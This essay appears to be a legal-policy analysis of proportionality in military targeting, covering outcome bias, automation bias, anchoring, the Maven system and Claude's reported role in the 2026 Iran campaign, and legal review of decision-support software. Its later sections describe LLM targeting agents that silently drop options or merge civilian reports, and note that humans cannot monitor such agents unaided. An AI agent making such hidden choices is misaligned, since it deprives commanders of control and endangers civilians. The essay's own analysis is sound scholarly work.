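Investigators have to judge a strike by what the commander could have known beforehand, even though they already know the outcome. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, tested whether people can ignore the outcome. They described three military decisions and gave all participants the same facts about what the commander knew. Some participants then read that civilians had died, and others read that none had. If people applied the law as written, both groups would reach the same verdicts.

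One scenario drew on an air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, in September 2009. Taliban fighters had stolen two fuel trucks, which got stuck on a river bank, and local people came to take the fuel. German forces called in an American jet, and the bombing killed up to 142 people, most of them civilians. German prosecutors cleared the officers who called in the strike because the officers had not known civilians were there.

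Furze (2019), in *How do you judge tough military decisions?*, describes an experiment in which all four groups showed outcome bias. The groups were Australian officers, Israeli students with combat experience, Israeli students without it, and students in Melbourne. Most participants were influenced to some degree by the outcome, and tended to call the decision lawful if it had ended well and unlawful if it had ended badly. The Israeli students with combat experience were the least affected, and the Australian officers were less affected than some of the others. Broude and Levy cautiously suggest that people with operational experience may be less prone to the bias than legal experts.

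Furze gives no figures for the size of these differences, so it is hard to say how much choosing experienced investigators would help. Such investigators may also have other biases, such as sympathy for a fellow officer. Levy warns that experienced decision-makers can be overconfident. She also points out that people take fewer risks when they expect others to judge them with hindsight. This caution could protect civilians, but it could also lead a commander to reject a lawful and necessary attack.

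### The argument for a formula

These experiments suggest an argument for quantitative aids. The proportionality rule is the same for everyone, so the same strike should be judged the same way whoever is on duty. In practice, an officer's judgement seems to depend on their nationality and politics, and an investigator's may depend on luck. A formula gives the same answer for the same inputs, whatever the user's nationality or politics. On this view, using a formula would be fairer to civilians than relying on human judgement.

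Research on prediction in other fields strengthens the argument. Since the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 review, many studies have compared experts' forecasts with those of simple statistical rules, for example on which students will do well or which released prisoners will reoffend. The rules have usually done about as well as the experts, and often better, even when they used only a few facts. A rule gives each fact the same weight every time, while a person may weigh it differently from day to day. A formula fitted to someone's own past judgements can even predict better than that person, because it keeps their general approach and removes the day-to-day variation.

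Each of these comparisons needed a known outcome, such as which prisoners reoffended, so that researchers could see whose forecasts had been closer. Parts of a proportionality decision can be scored the same way. If one officer expects the night strike on the apartment block to kill 12 people and another expects 30, a count afterwards will show who was closer. Over many strikes, a statistical rule might prove more accurate than both officers.

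No count can show whether 12 deaths were excessive, so there is no outcome to check that judgement against. Agreement among experts cannot replace such a check because, as Statman and colleagues point out, it is necessary for a reliable judgement but not sufficient, since experts can agree on a mistake.

A formula could therefore make verdicts uniform without making them right. Suppose the law allows no more than 50 civilian deaths in a strike on a certain kind of headquarters, and a force is considering 100 such strikes, each expected to kill 60 civilians. Officers with varying personal limits might approve 45 of them. A program with its limit set at 50 would approve none, and one with its limit set at 70 would approve all 100. Both programs are consistent, but the second would approve more than twice as many unlawful strikes as the officers. In reality nobody knows the correct limit, so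 nobody could tell which program was right.

Uniformity has some value in itself. It seems unfair for a family's safety to depend on which officer is on duty. Outsiders can also debate a single published limit more easily than hundreds of separate decisions, but armed forces keep such limits secret. The law allows reasonable commanders to differ, although a tenfold range across the middle half of experts' answers is a large difference to allow.

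A force could reduce the variation without a formula by asking several officers to judge a strike separately and then taking the middle answer. The result would depend much less on any one person. But a panel of Americans would probably settle on a higher number than a panel of Israelis, and the procedure would not show which panel was right.

Software could check people's decisions for contradictions, just as researchers could check a language model's. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested the lawyers in their study for contradictions by checking whether approval ever fell when the purpose became more important or the risk to rights became smaller. A military staff could apply the same test to its records. If an officer had rejected a strike expected to kill 20 people and then approved one expected to kill 30 for a less important target, the software could show the two decisions side by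 side. The officer might have a good reason for the difference or might change one of the decisions. The test would not catch an officer who was consistently too permissive.

### Clearer questions and training

To make the rule less vague, Kremnitzer wants commanders to describe the expected advantage as precisely as possible and, where they can, in lives saved. He also suggests asking how many of their own civilians they would think it acceptable for the enemy to kill for a similar advantage. This could expose a double standard, though someone willing to accept heavy losses on both sides would still set a high limit. Kremnitzer also prefers a stricter rule, under which the advantage must significantly outweigh the harm. That might lower the number of civilian deaths people accept, but they would still have to decide what "significantly" means.

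He would also have commanders work through the fuller proportionality test that courts use in other areas of law. They would consider whether the purpose is legitimate, whether the attack would achieve it and whether a less harmful way exists, before comparing harm with benefit. In his own experiment with Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Alon, the lawyers approved 75.9% of the plans when the researchers counted only the final comparison, and 45.2% when a plan had to pass all four steps. One would expect fewer plans to pass a test with more steps, but the fuller test did not make the lawyers more responsive to the facts or reduce the influence of their politics.

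Training people on cases can also make their judgements more consistent. Courts have decided too few proportionality cases to provide much guidance, so Kremnitzer proposes mock trials on different situations. Levy suggests showing investigators decisions that ended well along with ones that ended badly, and perhaps using virtual reality to give them a sense of conditions in the field.

Levy compares military expertise to that of chess players, who learn to recognise thousands of positions. The comparison fits estimating casualties better than judging whether they are excessive. A chess player who misjudges a position may lose the game and learn from it. An officer can similarly learn from the outcome of an attack that a casualty estimate was too low, but not that the accepted toll was excessive. In a mock trial, officers learn what the judges think. This could make them more consistent, and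 perhaps better at giving reasons, but whether their judgement of proportionality improves depends on the judges. Statman and colleagues note that Israeli and American officers already learn the same legal requirement and apply it differently.

### Procedure and investigation

Amichai Cohen, another Israeli legal scholar, thinks people who search for a correct number misunderstand the rule. In his view, the drafters left "excessive" vague on purpose, and the rule protects civilians mainly by requiring care. He says that in the few cases where international criminal courts convicted someone of breaking the rule, the accused had not taken all precautions, and that no court has convicted anyone only because the toll was too high. Cohen would have commanders gather the information a reasonable commander would gather, plan to minimise harm, warn civilians where possible and leave the decision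 to whoever knows most about the likely effects. He would also require the force to investigate independently after any civilian casualties.

This approach has the advantage that an outsider can check most of these steps. It is much easier to establish whether anyone looked at a recent image of the school at Minab than whether a given number of deaths would have been excessive. Software can help by recording which sources the staff consulted and which alternatives they considered.

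But precautions cannot replace the comparison, which the treaty requires separately. The experiment's scenarios ruled out any less harmful way to attack the headquarters, and the experts still had to say how many deaths they would accept.

His approach also depends on honest and competent investigations. *Whose perception of justice?* says that IHL requires states to investigate possible violations but gives very little explicit guidance on how. Broude and Levy's results suggest that investigators will find it hard to ignore the outcome. InDaily's *Can the Israeli military be trusted to investigate itself?* (2026) reports that critics call the Israeli army's internal investigations slow and biased. The army decided not to open a criminal investigation into the strikes of April 2024 that killed the Australian aid worker Zomi Frankcom and six colleagues, which Australia's prime minister called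 an "outrage".

Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman also give some weight to precautions. They would keep the proportionality rule because experts agree about extreme cases, and the drafters may have had only those in mind. For the many cases in between, they consider telling states to hold back when in doubt. They worry that this could leave a state's own people exposed to attack, so they suggest it might apply only when the state's existence is not at stake. But a government at war can easily convince itself that the state's existence is at stake, and it would then be free to use its own judgement just when the fighting was heaviest.

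They expect that the duty to cause no more harm than necessary will give civilians considerable protection where the proportionality rule does not, but they also call for experiments on whether people apply it properly. Deciding whether an alternative is good enough also requires judgement, as the choice between the night and noon strikes shows. Officers may disagree less about such choices than about what is excessive, but the experiment did not test this.

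### The commander's character

Steven de Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan argue in *In Bello Proportionality* (2022) that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. They suggest viewing proportionality through virtue ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that focuses first on a person's character and then on what someone with good judgement and proper concern for others would do.

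This fits some of what people condemn in military decisions. Two officers may approve the same strike, which is expected to kill 12 people. If one first looks for alternatives and seriously considers the families' lives, and the other takes no interest, they behave differently even if reasonable commanders might accept both choices. Concern for civilians may also lead an officer to question a doubtful estimate or ask for another hour of surveillance.

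However, two conscientious officers could still set very different limits on civilian deaths in an attack on the headquarters, such as 30 and 200, and people living nearby would be much safer under the lower limit. A court also cannot easily judge an officer's character from a single strike. An army that has watched the officer make many decisions can judge it better, so assessing character is more useful for selecting and training commanders than for deciding whether a particular attack was lawful.

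## What happens when commanders rely on a machine's output

Even a conscientious officer relies on the information that staff and their software present. If the software has already determined the facts, the options or the conclusion, the officer may have little influence over which strikes go ahead.

The legal scholar Taylor Woodcock distinguishes decision-support systems that recommend a verdict, such as "this strike is proportionate", from those that supply information, such as how many civilians are in an area. Woodcock considers AI unfit to recommend verdicts on proportionality because a machine-learning model assesses an attack by how well it matches patterns in past data, whereas the law requires an assessment of the circumstances of the particular attack and the value of the lives at risk.

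Systems that only supply information can also shape the decision. Suppose a program counts the civilians near a target, and its training data come from operations in which analysts treated any man carrying a weapon as a fighter. The screen shows three fighters and two civilians, so the commander weighs two civilian deaths. The commander does the weighing, but the count already depends on a legal classification that the commander may never have considered. Anna Rosalie Greipl gives another example in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025). A program that looks for threats in the way people walk may flag a disabled civilian as a threat, because its training data included few people who move like that. If that result fits what the officer expected to see, nobody is likely to notice the mistake.

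Woodcock's thesis, *Human-machine (learning) interactions* (2026), applies the idea of "choice architecture", the way the presentation of options steers a choice, to software that produces targets, detects civilians or analyses their behaviour. The steering can happen in several ways, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Automation bias

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by treating a baker as a fighter because the software flagged him. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when a crew stops looking for children because the screen shows none.

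*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested errors of commission in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, though they did not know its responses were random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

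| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions on firing reversed when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Answers correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, participants were less accurate than chance after the robot disagreed with them. The robot's appearance mattered little. Participants changed 67.9% of the answers disputed by a talking humanoid and 65.1% of those disputed by a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box, which is closer to how military software looks.

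The participants had some reason to defer to the robot, since they were unsure of their first answers and it is sensible to change your mind when a more accurate adviser disagrees. Their mistake was to assume that the robot was good at the task. In the second experiment they rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, although nobody had shown them any results. Military staff can be in a similar position, because they may never learn whether a person the software flagged was a fighter.

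A much larger experiment found a similar tendency. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After each answer, most participants received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and the advice was wrong about half the time. They changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts a person about half the time, so participants switched to the adviser's answer in roughly 46% of disagreements, assuming that hardly anyone changed an answer the adviser had confirmed.

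People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. Their estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Some of these switches corrected a mistake, so a lower rate is not always better.

Later evidence suggests that military personnel may do this task differently from the general public. Horowitz and Kahn had defended using the public by saying there was no reason to expect a difference. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and better at matching their trust to the adviser's reliability.

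Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain this but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were the 45% of invitees who volunteered, and all attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets also took the test in May 2025, about two years after the results for the public came out, and many people had started using chatbots in the meantime.

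It would therefore be wrong to apply the lay figures directly to a trained targeting staff. Training may make officers less deferential, but other conditions could make them more deferential. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An analyst who has seen 200 correct outputs in a row has more reason to stop checking than a participant who has seen a dozen random ones. The analyst may also be tired or have a superior waiting for an answer.

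### Advice about whose lives to risk

Identifying an aircraft is a question of fact. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied a judgement closer to proportionality by asking 62 American military cadets to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. The cadets had spent three months in a simulated command centre, 41 working with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one.

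The cadets chose among five options, ranging from one in which all the soldiers would die and all the civilians would live, with about six million deaths in total, to the reverse, with about four million. Each cadet answered once, then again after receiving advice to minimise total deaths, and a third time after receiving advice to minimise civilian deaths.

Thirty of the cadets, about 48%, changed their answer after the first piece of advice, and 28 of them changed it again after the second. Advice from the robot had almost the same effect as advice from the human, although some cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals. About two-thirds of the cadets ended with their original answer, while 19 became more protective of civilians and one became less so.

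These results suggest that advice can change judgements of value as well as judgements of fact. The human adviser did just as well as the machine, so the results do not show that machines are unusually persuasive. With such small groups, however, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. All the cadets heard the two pieces of advice in the same order, so the experiment cannot show whether the argument for protecting civilians was stronger or merely came last. The dilemma also differs from the legal test, which never permits a force to sacrifice civilians deliberately to save its soldiers.

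A robot adviser's mistake can affect more strikes than a human adviser's, even though the two have an equal effect on the people they advise. A headquarters may have dozens of human advisers who disagree with one another, but if one program advises every officer, the same mistaken weighting can affect every strike.

### Anchoring

A commander can reject a machine's answer and still be influenced by it. In a 2006 experiment by the psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, legal professionals rolled a pair of dice, loaded to total either three or nine, before recommending a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled nine recommended about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled three. Sentencing resembles a proportionality judgement in that no outcome can show which number was right.

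Casualty estimates are less arbitrary than dice rolls, so it is reasonable for commanders to take them into account. But a bad estimate can influence a commander as much as a good one. Suppose an officer who studied an apartment block without the machine's estimate would expect a night strike to kill 30 people. The machine's estimate is 12, and the officer settles on 21, halfway between the two. This is an improvement if the strike would in fact kill 12, but if families have taken in relatives and it would kill 30, the officer now expects nine too few deaths.

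Anchoring also weakens the safeguard of asking several officers for separate judgements. If all of them have already seen the number 12, their answers will probably cluster around it, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation even though it is partly due to their having seen the same number.

Experiments by Holbrook and colleagues show how agreement can mislead in this way. When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although the agreement was random and so was no evidence that they were right. When the robot disagreed and they kept their answer, their confidence fell by eight or nine points.

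There is less evidence on the effect of casualty figures, since the experiment by Statman and colleagues was inconclusive on this point. Researchers could test it more directly by giving officers files that are identical except for a machine estimate of 6, 12 or 24 deaths, telling them the estimate might be wrong, and asking for their own estimate and their verdict on proportionality.

### Loss of skill

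A person can check a machine's work only if they can do at least part of the task themselves, and there is some evidence from medicine that this ability can fade quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes could account for part of the fall.

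People can also learn a machine's mistakes. In the experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images with help from an AI that consistently got one borderline type wrong. Participants who had worked with the AI kept making the same error without it. They also made it with evenly balanced images, as if they had learned a mistaken rule, and in one experiment their errors did not decline with further practice.

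Neither study involved soldiers, but both bear on the common assurance that a human can always take over. An analyst who has learned to recognise fighters from a program's output may repeat the program's errors in a supposedly independent check. An officer who has never estimated casualties by hand may not notice that an estimate of 12 is too low for a crowded building. Forces could test for these problems by occasionally having staff work without the software and comparing their results with those of colleagues who have never used it.

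### Speed and the campaign against Iran

Time pressure gives people a reason to accept the answer already on the screen. In the harder rounds of Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants had less time to look at an aircraft and saw a more obscured image. They changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often than in the easier rounds. The effect is small, and it is impossible to tell how much of it came from the shorter time and how much from the poorer image. The shortest time limit was seven seconds, so the result is also weak evidence of how a staff would behave with ten minutes instead of an hour.

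The 2026 American campaign against Iran raised these concerns on a large scale. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the Maven Smart System as software that combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 the command responsible for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets. A user can select one, compare the aircraft or missiles that could strike it, order the strike and watch the result. The software ranks the weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.

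Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was used in this system, but accounts of its role differ. According to Washington Post and Guardian reports summarised by The Decoder, Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, and Palantir's system also recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helps other parts of Maven work together and does not recommend targets.

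These accounts may describe different layers of one system. Which component chose a target may make little difference to the officer at the screen, but it matters to anyone who later investigates a mistake, because an error in image recognition and an error in a language model's summary need different remedies. If the reported evaluation of legal grounds extended to proportionality, which is unclear from the reports, it would also come close to the kind of system Woodcock considers unfit.

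CSIS calls the first day's total of about 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, put it at nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, long before Maven existed, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The pace later fell. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

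According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, 1,000 strikes in a day leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That would be the time available if one person decided every strike in turn. Twenty teams working in parallel would have almost half an hour for each, and planners had prepared many targets before the war. The calculation shows how many decisions the system had to handle, but only internal records could show how long anyone spent on them.

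According to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, Cooper has said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI does in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Lyngaas reports that a Pentagon official told CNN the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using AI lawfully. To judge how much the human decisions mattered, an outsider would need to know how often officers rejected targets, what they examined before deciding, and whether they rejected the right ones.

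CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour, but the figures it gives are about speed and staffing, not rigour. In exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The smaller cell has far fewer people who might recognise a building or question a report. Defense One concludes from the school strike at Minab that targeting had outpaced checking. One strike is weak evidence about the whole campaign, but such an imbalance is a plausible result of automating targeting faster than checking.

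### When software interprets the order

Newer systems may influence a decision much earlier than a recommendation does. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) examines agents built on large language models. Such an agent is given a goal in ordinary language, breaks it into steps, uses other software to carry them out, checks the results and revises its plan. Davidovic says it is unclear how far armed forces already use such agents to combine battlefield data, but the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for developing them for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

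In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander asks an AI agent which of several trucks a hostage may be in. The agent detects a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes on three cameras and gives an answer with a probability. Older software could do this only if someone had programmed the search in advance. The agent can also send another drone to look, treat the evidence it has as sufficient, or accept a lower level of confidence because its memory includes an earlier case in which tree shade changed a vehicle's apparent colour.

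Each of these steps involves a choice that an analyst or commander might otherwise have made. In the apartment case, a commander might ask for ways to silence the command post "before the crossing". An agent could consider only options for tonight and leave out noon tomorrow. It might also treat two reports, each of six people in the building, as describing the same family, and enter six residents instead of 12. The commander would then approve or reject a strike without knowing that the agent had made either choice.

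Davidovic argues that human judgement must be part of the explanation for a strike. She compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer passed on the evidence against him but left out a video supporting his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's selection of evidence explains the mistake. She calls a human's final approval "little more than window-dressing" when an agent selects the evidence.

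Davidovic argues that having people design and test the agent does not ensure that human judgement guides its actions, because an agent that rewrites its own plan and draws on its memory may act in ways that neither the developer's nor the commander's intentions explain. She also argues that a person could not monitor the agent as it works, because it makes too many choices too quickly to follow. The monitor would have to be another AI, and the human would then be judging whether that monitor works properly rather than whether the evidence supports a strike.

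Her argument seems right about hidden choices but too sweeping about final approval. Commanders have always relied on evidence that others selected, and the police officer in her analogy is human. If such selection made a commander's judgement empty, it would have been empty in every large headquarters. However, an agent may remove the chance to ask the person who made the selection why they left something out, and to hold that person responsible. A system that listed the sources it discarded, the reports it merged and its interpretation of the order would partly restore that chance.

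Final approval can also still change the outcome. A commander who knows that a river crossing has been postponed can reject a well-supported strike whose value depended on the crossing. Approval becomes a formality when the commander has only the information the agent supplied and no time to get more. A force could measure how often this happens by planting errors in exercises and counting how many of them the commanders catch.

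### When relying on the tool is right

Distrust of a machine's output can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

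On questions of fact, how much to rely on a program depends on whether it is more accurate than the analyst. Suppose an analyst identifies 70% of vehicles correctly and a program 90%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree about 34% of the time, and the program will be right in about four-fifths of those disagreements. An analyst who always defers to the program will be right 90% of the time, but overruling it in a random half of the disagreements lowers that to 80%. Frequent overruling therefore does not show careful judgement. The analyst can improve on the program's accuracy only by recognising cases in which it is likely to be wrong, such as when a road has flooded or a family has moved.

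Nobody can score judgements of excessiveness in this way, but better facts and more time can still improve them. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, told an interviewer that before such tools, analysts spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software halved the time spent gathering data, the share for analysis could rise to more than 50%, provided that commanders did not use the time saved to strike more targets.

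The War on the Rocks article proposes using AI to challenge targeting recommendations. A second system could search for reasons against a strike, bring up similar past cases, or point out what the expected damage would mean for allies and local people. In the apartment case, it might raise the option of striking at noon, which nobody had considered. This seems a better use of a language model than asking it for a verdict, because a commander can assess an objection on its merits. But the second system needs different sources from the first. If both use the same outdated database, the second will probably confirm the first one's mistake.

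### Do the proposed remedies work?

A common proposal is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues suggest giving people time to deliberate before the advice arrives, or giving advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced over-reliance on AI in planning healthy meals.

Their own results show the limits of this remedy. Participants in the drone simulation had already given an answer, and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed. The aircraft and cadet experiments also asked for a first answer before giving advice. None of these experiments had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so answering first may still have helped, but it clearly does not always keep people from being swayed by the advice.

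Recording an analyst's first answer also reveals disagreement with the software. If an analyst wrote "civilian" and changed it to "fighter" after seeing the software's answer, the staff could send the case to someone who has seen neither answer. A force could also treat the two kinds of disagreement differently. If the software labels a person "civilian" and the analyst chooses "fighter", the attack would wait for a check. If the software's label is "fighter" and the analyst chooses "civilian", the label alone would never be enough to reverse the analyst's answer. The force would miss some genuine targets, but this approach fits the legal presumption that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian.

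General warnings about uncertainty seem to have little effect on whether people follow a machine's advice. The robot in the drone simulation said that it was fallible, and people followed it anyway. Horowitz and Kahn described some AI advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, but the better description raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points. A specific warning might work better, such as "12 deaths if the families are alone, 24 if they have taken in relatives".

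Requiring written reasons makes a decision easier to review but may not make it more independent. Tossell and colleagues asked the cadets to explain their answers after each piece of advice. About half still changed their answers in line with the first recommendation, and no more than 8% of the explanations at either stage said the writer was simply following the adviser. Most gave a moral argument, such as reducing the number of deaths. Some cadets may have been persuaded, and others may have followed the advice first and found a reason afterwards. An officer's reasons would be more informative if they had to include a fact the software had not supplied.

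Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing values together, because the cadets' judgements shifted one way and then back when they heard the values one at a time. A screen could show the case for the night strike beside the case for the noon strike, with neither marked as preferred. The experiment supports this idea only indirectly, because no cadet saw both arguments at once.

Slower review of strikes with high casualty estimates would be feasible even in a fast campaign. If 50 of 1,000 daily strikes had such estimates, giving each an extra half-hour would take 25 hours of work, or about three officers on eight-hour shifts. As with casualty limits, though, this review would miss strikes whose estimates were wrongly low. Reviewing 20 randomly chosen low-estimate strikes a day would add ten hours and give the force some idea of how many such errors it was missing.

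Greipl thinks time requirements and similar safeguards may reduce the risks but are unlikely to be enough, because assumptions enter a system long before an officer uses it. Davidovic would keep some of an agent's rules in fixed code that no language model interprets, such as a rule that the agent must always ask a human before merging two reports about civilians. Like most of the other remedies, this one has a sensible rationale, but no published trial has tested it in a targeting staff. A force that already runs large exercises with these systems could run such a trial by randomly assigning teams to different screens and procedures, planting errors such as wrong targets and omitted families in the data, and counting how many each team finds.

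## Who must decide, and what the law requires of the tools

Trials like these could show which procedures keep an officer's judgement independent of the software. Lawyers disagree about whether the law requires that independence. Some read the proportionality rule as requiring a human to judge whether the expected harm is excessive. Others think the rule only forbids excessive attacks and lets a commander use any reliable method to avoid them, including relying on a program's assessment.

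### The case for a human judgement

Article 57 of *Additional Protocol I* addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and software cannot owe a legal duty. The ICRC's position is that software may inform legal judgements but not replace them. It applies this position to casualty estimates in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel.

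Article 57 establishes who is responsible, but not how that person must reach the decision. Similarly, a taxpayer must declare the right income but may use a program to add it up. Article 51(5)(b) states the proportionality rule without mentioning a decision-maker. According to the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, the rules on distinction and proportionality bind people, not weapons, and the law does not require a weapon to make legal determinations.

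The International Criminal Court's requirement that the perpetrator made the value judgement gives some further support for requiring a human judgement. A commander who let a program decide might have a defence that a commander who weighed the harm would lack. It would be odd to reward commanders for not thinking, so the drafters probably assumed that a person would do the weighing. But that assumption does not amount to a rule that a person must do it.

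In *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare* (2016), a chapter on autonomous weapons, Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti base a broader argument on administrative law, under which an official who has discretion must actually use it. A licensing officer who rejects every application under a fixed rule, without looking at anyone's circumstances, acts unlawfully even if most applicants deserved rejection. Lieblich and Benvenisti argue that an army has comparable power over the other side's civilians and owes them a comparable duty to consider each case. In their view, a machine only carries out decisions people made earlier. The same objection seems to apply to an officer who approves whatever the software recommends.

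Critics can reply that an army differs from a licensing office because it owes enemy civilians much less than a government owes its citizens, and that governments also use fixed rules when they have thousands of cases to decide. But the argument does not depend on this comparison, because a force can hardly meet its treaty duties with a judgement made entirely in advance. The treaty defines a military objective by "the circumstances ruling at the time", requires constant care, and obliges a force to cancel an attack when it becomes apparent that the facts have changed.

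### The case for judging the result

On the opposing view, the attack need only be lawful on the information available, however the commander reached the decision. Commanders already rely on analysis, legal advice and building-occupancy tables that they could not reproduce. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher defended a version of this view in 2013, arguing that people exercise judgement over an autonomous weapon when they decide to deploy it and set its limits.

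This position is strongest for a very strict program. Suppose the program approves strikes on command posts only when the estimate is at most one civilian casualty, and every competent commander would accept that toll for such a target. Its approvals would be lawful even if nobody thought about the individual strikes, and civilians might be safer than under officers with looser standards.

The example works only while its assumption about the target holds. If the attacker postpones the river crossing, the command post may no longer justify the loss of even one life, and someone has to notice that change. The example also avoids the most difficult cases. It is reasonable to rely on a program when there is evidence that it is reliable, and a force can get such evidence for a count of residents but not for a verdict that 12 deaths are acceptable.

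The treaty does not expressly require a human to weigh each strike separately, so the textual argument is weaker than its supporters sometimes suggest. But where competent officers disagree about how much civilian harm is acceptable, a commander who just adopts a program's assessment cannot adequately explain to an investigator why the attack was proportionate. In those cases, the safer reading is that a person must make the judgement and be able to explain it.

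### Testing, stopping and keeping records

A commander needs grounds for trusting the software even when it supplies only facts. The ICRC considers that relying on one system's output alone is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess information from all available sources. Users also need a way to judge the system's limits in the circumstances. Older rule-based software always gives the same output for the same input, which makes mistakes easier to trace. Machine-learning systems can fail in ways that testers did not anticipate, and an enemy will try to deceive these systems.

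Testing also has statistical limits. If a program makes no mistakes in 300 independent test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 1% (at the 95% confidence level). Over the 13,000 targets that the White House counted in Iran, a 1% rate would mean about 130 errors. To lower the upper bound to 0.1%, or 13 errors, the program would have to complete about 3,000 test cases without a mistake. Both calculations assume that the test cases resemble the war in which the force will use the program.

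A force has to test the people and the software together, because the manufacturer's error rate for a program doesn't reflect how analysts work with it. Suppose analysts working alone miss 15% of occupied buildings and a program misses 10%. Together they will miss only 1.5% if the analysts keep looking as carefully and the two sets of errors are unrelated, but 10% if the analysts stop looking.

The duty to cancel an attack when the facts change also affects how a force should set up its software. Approval for the noon strike depends on the residents being out, the command post being in use and the crossing going ahead. If the system stores those conditions with the approval, it can alert the officer when one of them changes, but the alert must reach someone who can still stop the strike.

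Software that keeps learning during a campaign may also come to differ from the version the force tested. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), proposed that such weapons should not be able to change their mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through real-time learning. The same reasoning applies to decision-support software, although the draft does not cover it.

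No article of *Additional Protocol I* expressly requires a force to log what its software displayed. Article 87 does require commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches, which is hard if nobody knows what a decision was based on. Since the law judges commanders on the information available at the time, a useful record would include the version of the program, the age of its data, the options on the screen, and anything the officer changed. Such a record could also protect a careful officer by helping to show that the screen showed three residents when thirty were at home.

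### Whether legal review covers decision-support software

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A new missile clearly needs this review. A program that counts residents or proposes targets is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, so whether it needs review depends on whether it counts as a "means or method" of warfare.

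The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued that Article 36 reviews should cover decision-support systems. A state that reviewed only the missile would overlook the component most likely to cause a strike on the wrong building. The objection is that almost everything in a headquarters influences attacks, including maps, radios and weather forecasts, and lawyers cannot review all of it.

The software's function is a workable test of whether it needs review. A program that nominates people for attack, or whose casualty estimate determines which strikes go ahead, affects how a force fights much more directly than a weather forecast does, so its use can reasonably be called a method of warfare. A general-purpose map would not need review, but the same map with a layer marking suspected fighters might.

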